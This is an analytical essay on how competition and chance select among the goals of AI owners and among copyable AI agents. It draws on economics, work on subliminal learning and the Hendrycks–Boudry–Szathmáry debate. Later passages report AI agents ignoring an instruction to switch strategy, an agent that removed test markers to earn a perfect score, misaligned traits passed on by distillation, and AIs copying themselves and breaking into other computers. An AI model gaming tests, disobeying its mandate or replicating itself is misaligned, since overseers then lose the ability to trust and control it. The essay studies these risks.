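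Random changes in a firm's sales can also be extreme. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) puts the chance of a firm's sales being multiplied or divided by more than 150 at about one in a thousand, if all firms follow the same distribution. Such a change would be almost impossible under a normal distribution.

The measured relationship between firm size and volatility implies that a firm with a thousand times the sales of another is about a quarter as volatile. If firms were collections of equal and independent parts, it would be about a thirtieth as volatile. Luck therefore still matters for the very large companies that own AI.

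Growth that looks random to an economist may still have causes that company accounts don't record, such as an owner's ambition. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* accepts that randomness often reflects human ignorance. Critics have also challenged the random-walk view, for example in *Firm growth and the illusion of randomness*, which drew a published reply in 2015. But the studies do show that we can't safely infer that a firm's goals or methods caused its rapid growth.

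Chance alone can easily produce a long period of success. Suppose two equally good owners start level, and the gap between them follows a random walk for ten years. The chance that the same owner is ahead at the end of every year is about 35%, while the chance that each is ahead at the end of exactly five years is only about 6%. Someone who saw one owner lead for a decade would probably attribute the lead to that owner's character, even though it was due to chance.

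Chance can also make a firm's risk of failure change with age. In a 1991 model by the management scholar Daniel Levinthal, an organisation starts with a stock of resources that changes at random, and it fails when the stock runs out. No organisation in the model learns or is better than another. Gaël Le Mens, Michael Hannan and László Pólos have also modelled organisations' fortunes as a random walk. If the starting stock is three times the standard deviation of a year's change, the risk of failure is about 0.3% in the first year, rises to 5.5% in the fourth and falls to about 2% by the twentieth. Few firms fail at first because it takes time to use up the stock. The risk later falls because the firms still in business have mostly had good luck and built up reserves.

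Researchers could easily read the falling risk as proof that competition has removed the worst firms. For listed companies, the risk is roughly constant.

Competition can stop favouring skill after a while. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulate 50 firms, each with a score made up of skill and luck. Skill is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. In each round, new firms replace the 10% of firms with the lowest scores. The proportion of skilled firms keeps rising if luck changes every round, or if each firm keeps its initial luck for life and luck follows a normal distribution.

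The result changes if lifelong luck has a *long tail*, meaning that enormous luck is rare but not negligible. The proportion of skilled firms then rises at first but later falls back towards half, so firms that have survived 100 rounds are less likely to be skilled than those that have survived 20. With the long-tailed distribution that Denrell and colleagues use, 67% of newly created firms with scores above 1 are skilled, but only 53% of those with scores above 10. A score of 10 requires so much luck that one more point of skill makes little difference. With normally distributed luck, the proportion rises from 76% above a score of 1 to 94% above a score of 3.

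Early luck could give an AI company a lasting advantage. For example, the company might sign a cheap contract for chips just before a shortage and keep the customers it wins as a result. If rivals disappeared one by one, the last survivors might be the companies with the best contracts, whatever their owners' goals.

However, skill in this model adds a fixed amount to the score, whereas a goal that raises growth keeps adding to an owner's lead. In the model of compounding capital, the advantage and the luck both add to the logarithm of capital, and the luck is normally distributed. Great wealth would then remain good evidence that its owner's goal favours growth. Reality could fall between the two models, since real growth rates have fatter tails than a normal distribution. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which is often used to describe them, Denrell and colleagues' results imply that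 surviving further rounds eventually stops being evidence for or against skill.

### How many owners of AI are there?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25%. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

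Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Meta's share at roughly 10%. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split their combined 36% evenly and everyone else is small, the effective number of owners is between eight and nine. An uneven split would make that number lower.

The legal owner of a chip often doesn't decide how it is used. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, while Google and Meta use part of theirs for purposes such as choosing advertisements. The next table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of the computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, in units equal to the capacity of a million Nvidia H100 chips.

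| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the time, assuming new chips take three months to install. The five developers therefore used about 38% of the total. The effective number of developers among these five is 4.5.

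OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share may be rising quickly. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. Their combined share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

The number of owners changes again if we count the people who control these companies. Three people could decide what happens to about 35% of the world's AI computing power, because Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so their managers have more freedom, within limits set by many thousands of investors. Ownership of the hardware can also be unclear. Epoch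 AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside investors or data-centre developers may jointly own some of the chips it attributes to a technology company.

Governments could reduce the number further. Because American companies own at least 71% of the computing power, the effective number of home countries is below two. The American government doesn't necessarily direct those companies, and their chips aren't necessarily all in the United States. But if states took control of AI in an emergency, selection among companies might matter much less than what one or two governments wanted.

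Counting customers makes the number of people whose goals AI serves much larger. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training, and the other half to serve around a billion people. An obedient AI works towards a customer's goal while it answers that customer, but the customer uses the chips only briefly, and the payment helps OpenAI rent more of them. Customers therefore have the most influence on what AI does from day to day, while developers and the people who control them have more influence on whose resources grow.

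### The first few owners

With so few owners, selection is less reliable and the outcome depends more on who they are. Suppose 20% of the people who might found a leading AI company care only about growth. If five founders are picked at random from all these people, there is a 33% probability that none cares only about growth and a 6% probability that at least three do. If 1,000 are picked, the share who care only about growth will almost certainly be between 16% and 24%. A small group can therefore start with an unusual mix of goals, and weak selection may take centuries to change it.

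Early luck can also become permanent. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the proportion will probably end up between 43% and 57%. Investment in AI could work like the first urn if money flows to whichever of a few developers already has the most.

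Chance favours people who take risks. Suppose founders all have the same average log growth, but half are cautious, with an *s* of 10%, and half are bold, with an *s* of 30%. After 25 years, about one bold founder in 14 has more than nine times as much as the typical founder, compared with about one cautious founder in 180,000. The typical bold founder does no better than the typical cautious one, but the bold group's total capital grows faster because of its few enormous successes. In Price's terms, this counts as selection for boldness. The few people who end up owning most of the world's AI may therefore be unusually willing to take risks, whatever their other goals.

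## What happens when owners foresee the pressure and adapt?

In the models of luck and growth, bold founders get ahead without meaning to, and cautious founders don't react as they fall behind. Real owners can see who is gaining on them and change what they do. The argument about AI assumes that owners won't adapt in ways that cancel selection. In the 1950s, economists began to argue over a similar assumption about firms.

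### Travellers without a map

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so anyone who knows which road it is can predict where the surviving traffic will be. Alchian thought markets select firms in much the same way. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes a passage in which he wrote that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever reasoning or motive led to the profit.

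*One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) describes the controversy Alchian was joining. Two economists had argued in 1939 that business people set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs rather than by the calculations in economics textbooks. If markets select among firms, economists can often predict what the surviving firms will do without knowing how anyone decided.

Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that people decide whether a firm grows, whereas organisms don't decide how they grow. She also argued that Alchian's account relies on an unstated motive. Animals compete because they have more young than can survive, but people don't found firms by instinct, so competition between firms is fierce only if people want profits. People who want profits will try to change their surroundings as well as themselves. Alchian replied that the biology was only an illustration and that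 his theory didn't depend on it. In a separate paper on Penrose, Levallois suggests that such criticism involved cultural values as well as analysis.

For AI owners, the disagreement is mostly about how much they know. An owner who knew what it takes to survive competition would adapt. If every owner knew, they would all adapt, and competition would eliminate none of them.

In 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that most organisations can't adapt in time, and that selection itself makes organisations rigid. Customers and investors prefer an organisation that performs reliably and can account for what it does, which requires stable routines. Hannan and Freeman counted an organisation's stated goals among the features that are hardest and most dangerous to change. A rigid firm is therefore more exposed to selection, but if it survives, it is also more likely to keep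 its goal. Obedient AI might let a firm adapt and still keep its goal, because it could replace the firm's methods within days while leaving its mandate the same.

### Christiano's argument

In 2013 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that selection would have little to work on if owners planned well enough. He was answering the fear that competition will eventually strip away all altruism. The argument, which Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, quotes at length, has roughly four steps:

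1. Whatever someone wants for the future, more resources will help to bring it about.
2. A good planner will therefore gather resources as eagerly as someone who wants nothing else.
3. Planners who behave alike grow alike, so competition doesn't favour one of their goals over another.
4. People who would rather spend now than later do fall behind, so patience spreads.

Christiano thinks history looks different because animals don't reason backwards from distant outcomes. Animals that enjoyed food and sex multiplied without planning to. People plan better, but those who want to help others still tend to help them soon, while those who want power concentrate on getting it. Even good planners had no reliable way to pass on their plans, because children and new staff share only some of their parents' or employers' values. Christiano expected machines to improve both planning and the passing on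 of plans.

The research institute in the example of four owners fits this argument best, because the deep sea will probably still be there to study in thirty years. If all four owners reinvested everything, each would keep 25% of the total and end with about 23,700 units. Under its old habits, the institute would have spent about 1,600 units over thirty years and had 1,700 left, so waiting gives it about seven times as much in total to spend on research. The family can't use this strategy, because it wants to live well now and some of its members would die before it stopped saving.

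Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models the spread of values with the replicator equation,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

where $x_i$ is a group's share of the population, $f_i$ the rate at which the group spreads and $\bar f$ the average rate. Shares of influence or capital can take the place of shares of people. If every group spreads at the same rate, the bracket is zero and no share changes. In Price's terms, relative fitness no longer covaries with any goal. Apart from luck and changes of mind, the mix of goals would then stay as it was when the owners started to plan ahead. Foresight would protect the owners who already had a large share, whatever they wanted, and do nothing for those who had lost theirs.

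The first argument of this kind that Assadi knows of is a 2012 example by Carl Shulman. Two civilisations set out to colonise the universe. One wants to fill it with happy lives, while the other only wants to expand. The first can expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives once its probes have reached the last accessible galaxies. Until then, the only extra thing its probes need is a set of instructions about what to do at the end. Shulman supposed that carrying these might slow a probe by a trillionth, which would leave it a hundredth of a light-year behind when the pure expanders had travelled ten billion light-years.

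If there were unlimited room to expand, even this penalty would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them. But the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, which limits how long the race can last.

### How far patience helps

An owner's patience depends partly on what the owner wants, so Christiano's fourth step leaves some selection on goals. A standard model of saving shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose an owner's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of yearly spending, and each year of delay multiplies the value of that satisfaction by β. The best plan is then to spend a fraction 1 − β of the fortune every year and reinvest the rest, whatever the money is for and whatever return it earns. If two owners earn the same return, the ratio of the more patient owner's wealth to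 the other's is multiplied each year by the more patient owner's β divided by the other's.

| Value lost per year of delay, patient owner | Value lost per year of delay, less patient owner | Years for the ratio of their wealth to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 34 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 77 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 7,000 |

Owners therefore lose a lot through ordinary impatience but gain little extra from extreme patience. This supports Tomasik, who accepts that strategic altruists could remain competitive but doubts that caring about the next million years would help them displace companies and rich people who plan well over shorter periods. He also points out that a selfish person who expected to live for billions of years would be just as patient as an altruist.

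Christiano went on to argue that the future would probably be good, since he thought people's long-term preferences were mostly decent. Crawford replies that fanatics care about the future too. In one run of his model, 1% of people start out patient and well-meaning and spread at a rate of 1.5, 0.2% start out as fanatics and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The well-meaning group rises to just over 20% of the population and then shrinks as the fanatics overtake it. Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead indefinitely, but he thinks it equally implausible that the well-meaning would always spread faster than every fanatical group. Selection for patience would work against the family that wants comfort now, but it would not favor a generous foundation over an equally patient ethnic supremacist.

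### Goals that are hard to postpone

If a goal lowers its owner's log growth by *c* a year, then after *T* years the owner has $e^{-cT}$ times the wealth of a pure expander who started with the same amount. Shulman's colonists lose almost nothing because *c* is tiny and *T* is limited. Over a century, a goal that lowers annual growth by 0.1 percentage points leaves its owner with 90% of the expander's wealth. A reduction of 1 point leaves 37%, and a reduction of 5 points leaves less than 1%.

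Many goals require some spending every year, even if most of it can wait. A charity that wants to prevent malaria deaths can't save this year's victims by spending more in thirty years. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists other cases in which good people may be unable to copy the winning strategy. They may refuse to lie, or have fragile human beings to protect. The most competitive methods may involve the suffering or tyranny that they want to prevent.

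These costs aren't always large, since honesty is often profitable. Owners who share a scruple can also ask for a law that binds their competitors. If every mine owner has to pay for safety equipment, one who cares about safety is at much less of a disadvantage.

Carlsmith's hardest case is a competitor that wants only to expand and consume, which he calls a locust. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Colonists who wanted to use the galaxy for anything else would have to either fall behind or burn it up too. Similarly, an owner who cared only about having the largest firm could start a price war that wiped out profits across the market. A rival who wanted to fund a hospital with its profits could match those prices only by giving up the profits.

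An owner may also come to care about the strategy for its own sake. Carlsmith thinks competition encourages this, since those who directly want power or growth may have an advantage. This may have happened on a small scale in a simulated investment fund, where the AI agents in charge were told to switch to cutting emissions but failed to sell their profitable stocks. An owner can try to prevent this by writing the eventual purpose and a date into a mandate. But supervision costs money, and an owner who doesn't care what successors want can save that money.

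Setting a date for spending matters because there is usually an argument for waiting another year. In the model of saving, an owner whose β is almost 1 spends almost nothing. The institute might keep putting off spending on the deep sea, and after two centuries it would have acted just like an owner who had never cared about fish.

Competition may also leave owners with nothing to spend. Assadi suggests that today's wealth may be a brief exception. If fixed resources limit what people can produce and populations keep growing, incomes could fall back to subsistence. The firms that copied their most profitable rival ended up similarly, with equal market shares and no profit. Owners like these would keep their original goals, and selection among those goals would have stopped, but none could pay for what they wanted.

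Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of waste from the problem of locusts. Every firm in an unprofitable market would gain from an agreement to compete less, just as two countries in an arms race would gain from smaller arsenals. Better ways to make and enforce promises could help them reach such agreements. Locusts would have no reason to join one, because they like competing.

People who think hard about the future may also become less willing to act on it. Crawford expects those who care most about the future to hesitate before doing anything drastic, because they are more aware that they could be wrong about the consequences and about their own values. Someone with only short-term ambitions can reshape an institution for decades without such doubts. Reflection may also change the goal. A founder who has thought for years about the deep sea might decide that malaria matters more. The founder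 would probably see this change as an improvement, but it would fall under transmission in Price's equation.

### A future that almost nobody would choose

Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than the people they displaced, and most people would probably have rejected the change if asked.

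Christiano's argument doesn't rule out a future in which every AI owner keeps a different and admirable goal but postpones it to keep up with the others. Each goal's share of capital would stay constant while the world filled with data centres that nobody wanted for their own sake. This could continue until it became safe to stop.

According to Assadi, at least one of three conditions is probably necessary to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could agree to restrain themselves. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that people could ignore their competitors. Agreements can work without a government to enforce them. For example, in the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along by one spot each day, and policed the system themselves.

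Assuming that an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability is at least

$$P(\text{no government}) \times P(\text{no agreement} \mid \text{no government}) \times P(\text{no safe defence} \mid \text{neither}).$$

If each of these probabilities is 50%, the result is 12.5%. To get it down to 1%, someone equally confident in each safeguard would have to be nearly 80% sure that each would work, given that the earlier ones had failed. This calculation leaves out extinction and AI takeover, which would make an evolutionary future less likely but would be no better.

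Property law already gives owners something like a strong defence. The family in the example loses most of its share of the total, but nobody takes its house, and it keeps getting richer. It can ignore the race as long as courts protect what it has and prices don't rise faster than its wealth. Likewise, the Carlsberg Foundation doesn't need to outgrow every other owner to keep paying for science. This safety depends on the state enforcing the law against its richest citizens, however rich they become.

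The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people can deliberately override competition for long. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he argues that competition between firms, nations, cultures and other groups explains most of history's broad trends better than anyone's plans do. He thinks coordinating against competition is hard, and that the complex institutions people build to do it decay. A world government strong enough to control competition would probably also forbid settlement of other stars, since distant colonies could escape its control. Its decay would then cause civilisation to decline too.

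Hanson's *On Evolved Values* predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will knowingly want more descendants above everything else. He expects this under almost any political system. If a democratic government decided who could reproduce, evolution would favour people who were good at influencing that government. A cause can spread while the people who spread it decline. In Hanson's example, someone makes the colour purple more popular but reproduces less than rivals. Purple will eventually decline too, unless it helps its supporters reproduce. A foundation that spends its capital on winning converts might have the same problem, unless the converts bring in capital of their own.

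Hanson expects that a simple, direct desire to have descendants will guide behaviour better than people's current mix of habits and feelings. That seems plausible, but a planner with a different long-term goal could make the same calculations as one who wants descendants. Their behaviour would differ only when the planner with the other goal started to spend. Hanson's claim about decay is also less certain for smaller institutions, since Danish companies owned by foundations outlived other companies. However, new firms can replace a foundation-owned company that fails, whereas a world government would have no competitor ready to take over.

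*On the emergence of history's reins* is more hopeful that people will gain control of the world's direction, though not that they will use it well. For people to gain control, somebody powerful must be able to foresee new forces, care about the long term and be able to coordinate. AI could help with foresight and negotiation. But the essay also warns that AI systems optimising for narrow local objectives could intensify competition and leave less room for choice. Companies can now serve their owners' other values partly because their competitors are inefficient too.

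### How fast adaptation can outrun selection

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways for a population to adjust after its environment changes. They write mainly about AI agents, but farms make the model easier to picture. Each farm sows part of its land with rice, which grows only in wet years, and the rest with millet, which grows only in dry ones. All the farms have the same weather. Over time, a line of farms grows fastest if its share of rice equals the probability of a wet year. If that probability is *p* and the share is *f*, the expected log growth it loses per generation is

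$$R_p(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

Lo and Zhao call this loss *growth regret*. In their main example, the probability changes from 40% to 60%. One farm in 10,000 already sows 60% rice, and the rest sow 40%. The rest have a growth regret of 0.081, so the well-adapted farms' share grows by about 8% per generation relative to theirs.

The table shows how many generations it takes, on average, to reduce the whole population's regret to 1% of its initial level.

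| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection only: no farm ever changes its share of rice | 145 |
| Inherited learning: each generation closes 10% of the gap to the best share | 22 |
| Self-directed search, one variant: a trial first closes a random part of the gap, up to half, and learning follows | 6.2 |
| Self-directed search, ten variants: the same, but keeping the best of ten trials | 3.9 |

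Selection is slow mainly because the well-adapted farms are so rare at first that they need about 114 generations to become half of the population. Learning doesn't depend on their spread, and would work even if no farm had started with the right share. As the other farms learn, the two groups become more alike and selection between them weakens. Christiano expected this convergence, and the calculation here also gives its speed.

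Learning beats selection in the long run only if it is fast enough. If *Δ* is the well-adapted group's initial advantage in log growth (0.081 here), each generation must close more than a fraction $1-e^{-\Delta}$ of the gap, or about 7.8%. Slower learning can leave the population worse adapted in the long run than no learning, because it makes the less-adapted group good enough to avoid being replaced. Adding search to learning always speeds up adaptation, though each extra variant helps less than the one before. If variants cost money, the cheapest plan includes more of them when learning is slow, when trials are cheap, or when a single trial can make a lot of progress.

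By the same formula, at the four owners' growth rates, the three slower owners would need to close more than roughly 8% a year of the gap between their habits and the growth-minded owner's. A foundation could close much more of the gap at one board meeting by changing its spending policy. When owners know which strategy works and are willing to use it, they should usually adapt long before selection replaces them.

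But every trial in Lo and Zhao's model moves towards the target, and an outside evaluator always picks the best one. Real owners may copy the wrong thing from a successful rival. The model also has no goals of the kind owners have, because the share of rice is a strategy and growth is the only measure of success.

Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a wrong target. For example, it might reward farms for approaching 50% rice when 60% is best. Searching more gets the farms to 50% sooner, and their scores keep improving, but they never reach 60%. Lo and Zhao also mention a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code. One of its agents got a perfect score on a test for whether it made up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

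Selection eventually corrects the farms' mistake, because the few that always sowed 60% still grow faster. But their advantage is now only about 2% per generation, so they need roughly 450 generations to become half of the population. Competition removes the remaining error much more slowly because the other farms have already learned most of the right answer.

Owners can't rely on even this slow correction if they choose the wrong measure of their goal. Suppose the deep-sea institute tells its AI to judge every plan by how much the endowment grows. With a better search, the AI will find ways to grow the endowment sooner, including cancelling expeditions. Competition won't correct this mistake, because the institute will gain on its rivals. To correct it, someone with authority over the AI would have to remember what the money was for.

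## How does selection on copyable AI agents differ from selection on owners?

The deep-sea institute can't copy itself, but if one version of its AI raises money well, the institute can be running ten thousand copies of that version by the next morning. An AI *agent* is a model plus the instructions and tools it uses to carry out tasks. The fitness of a line of agents is the growth in the computing power that runs it.

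| | Owners | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A handful control most AI computing power, and many millions own some capital | Possibly millions of running copies, based on a few models |
| Time between generations | Years for a new manager, decades for an heir | Seconds for a new prompt, weeks or months for a new model |
| Cost of copying | High: a child takes decades to raise, and heirs must share the fortune | Almost nothing, though each copy needs chips to run on |
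| Fidelity of copying | Loose | Exact for a copied file, looser for a retrained model |
| Source of variation | Upbringing, new founders, changes of mind | Rewritten prompts, further training, deliberate redesign |
| Death | Permanent | Reversible if someone keeps the file |
| Foresight | Considerable | None in some experiments, but some future AIs may plan their own successors |
| Who decides which multiply | Customers, investors, courts and luck, mostly without meaning to | Developers, owners and users, mostly on purpose |

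Cumulative selection on owners is slow because new goals mostly arrive with new people, even though selection can act within an owner's lifetime. A line of agents that produced one new version an hour would go through 67 generations in less than three days, while a family would need about 2,000 years.

The risk of losing a trait by chance depends more on how many different models and prompts are in use than on how many agents there are. A million copies of one model with one prompt are a single variant, and they all disappear if the provider withdraws the model.

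Copying an agent leaves the original intact, whereas a founder who leaves a fortune to two heirs has to divide it between them. But agents still compete for computing power, and for the favour of whoever allocates it, because a chip that is running one agent can't run another at the same time.

### Four ways to inherit a trait

The most faithful way to reproduce an AI is to copy its *weights*, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The copy behaves as the original would, apart from any randomness in how it picks words. A *system prompt*, the standing text that a model reads before each task, is just as easy to copy exactly, but its effect can change when another model reads it, as it did in the tests that gave one written persona to three models.

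*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, which changes its behaviour but keeps most of its existing abilities. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that needs few computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to add to them. The correction's *rank* limits how complicated the correction can be.

Developers can also train one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). The student picks up some of the teacher's behaviour even if its developers can't access the teacher's weights, so a trait can pass from one company's AI to another's. This is the closest equivalent to owners copying a successful rival. But a model may take on traits that nobody can find in the text, while owners can usually copy only what they see.

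Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. This second model had never read the instruction about cats, but it now named cats more often as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the two models having started from the same weights. Training the second model to imitate anything the first wrote moves its weights towards the first model's, which also passes on the preference for cats.

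The effect can be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, training raised the share of a model's answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to 50%, but only when the test used the same system prompt as the training. Without any system prompt, the share was 13%. Transfer also peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished when the researchers retrained all of the model's weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that retraining all the weights also passes on the preference, though it takes more data, so Nief and colleagues' conclusion that LoRA causes the transfer now looks too strong.

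Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how closely related teacher and student models must be for hidden traits to pass between them. When both started as the same small model, 97% of students became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any student in the comparison group. The median rise among these was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, only 19% of students passed this test, and the median rise was 0.8 points. For models of different designs, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two larger models from different families. Hidden traits therefore pass mainly between closely related models.

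Screening the training text offers little protection against inherited traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher model's accurate paraphrases of ordinary text. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18 points when the text contradicted it. A developer who wants to know what a model might have inherited would do better to record which models wrote its training data and test those models directly.

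Cloud and colleagues passed on misaligned behaviour in this way, as well as harmless animal preferences. A developer who keeps the best-selling model and trains its successors on that model's writing may also spread traits that weren't visible in the sales figures.

### Wild or domesticated?

The best-known argument that selection will make AI dangerous, Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), predates most of this evidence. It rests on the claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

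In Hendrycks's scenario, companies give their AIs goals with limits such as "don't break the law", while less responsible companies choose weaker ones, such as "don't get caught breaking the law". An AI with the weaker limit can do everything the other can and a little more, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. Supervision costs money, so companies also reduce it whenever an AI has gone a long time without a mistake. Eventually AIs develop their own successors, perhaps making hundreds or thousands of changes an hour, and the original designers' intentions stop mattering. Hendrycks concludes that making some AIs safe would not be enough, because less altruistic ones would outcompete them.

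*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, calls a trait "selfish" if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less understandable successor would count as selfish under this definition, even if it only meant to be useful.

The first part of this scenario doesn't require disobedience. An AI that breaks the law when nobody is looking may be doing what its owner asked. In that case, competition favours the unscrupulous owner's instruction, and the AI spreads because it carries out that instruction.

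The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that the evolution of AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that selection becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. They compare AI to domestic animals. Attacking people may help a wolf defend its young, but a dog that does so is likely to be put down or kept from breeding. Likewise, people who decide which AIs to multiply can favour obedience, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

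On this view, domestication depends on who controls reproduction. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry calls house cats only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. He also concedes that breeders have selected some dogs for aggression towards other animals. Domestication would make AIs suit whoever breeds them, so an owner who wants to ruin competitors would breed a loyal AI that is good at ruining them.

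In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the warning in *Evolvable AI*. The paper distinguishes *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments that nobody controls. They expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do, because it can inherit what its parents learned and improve by design rather than by chance mutation. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want the reproduction of AI to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Whoever held that control would also decide which AIs everyone else could own.

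Boudry answers that they exaggerate how close the danger is. He notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that in many of their examples, developers vary prompts or models and keep those that score best on a human benchmark, which is domestication. He doesn't dispute that wild selection would be hard to stop, and points out in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that centuries of effort have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

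Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, gave three main reasons for concern. First, breeding can go wrong even under full control, because breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, and tests can miss rare disasters. For example, an AI that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks would complete a 10,000-task test without such a failure about nine times out of ten. Second, an AI that deceives people gains influence over them, which could help it escape their control. Third, AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions to do so, and have broken into other computers to do it.

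The point about testing is the strongest, because it applies even to breeders who do everything right. Self-copying is a necessary step towards an ecosystem, but Müller and colleagues acknowledge that it did not result from evolution. A population would also need copies that survive, vary and compete for computers whose owners don't remove the copies. Müller and colleagues also use the precautionary principle to argue for preparing for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This may be sensible policy, but it doesn't show how likely that outcome is.

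Part of the dispute is about where breeding ends and an ecosystem begins. An owner might let an AI create its own helpers, then check the accounts once a month and shut down any that lost money. The owner controls reproduction in principle, but in practice profitability determines which helpers survive. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose that risk assessments cover both the model and the whole system around it.

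### Twenty agents in a market for arithmetic

Most of this debate has been theoretical. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set out to observe selection directly. Each population had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

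Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer also cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each *token* (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents never learned the payment rules or their results and had no memory of earlier rounds, so none could plan.

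At the start, the average agent in each market lost just over 200 units a round. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market, or write no more than 100 tokens in the second.

Claude might also have tended to change prompts in particular ways when it rewrote them. A third condition tested for this by removing the money. In each round, the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten versions of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

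| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Original agents with descendants at the end | Share of the largest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens cost money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

In the second market, selection for shorter output also lowered accuracy, although nothing rewarded wrong answers. Claude does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, so agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82. The surviving prompts contain instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the first market include "Double-check your calculations". Selection on one trait of simulated firms likewise changed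 another.

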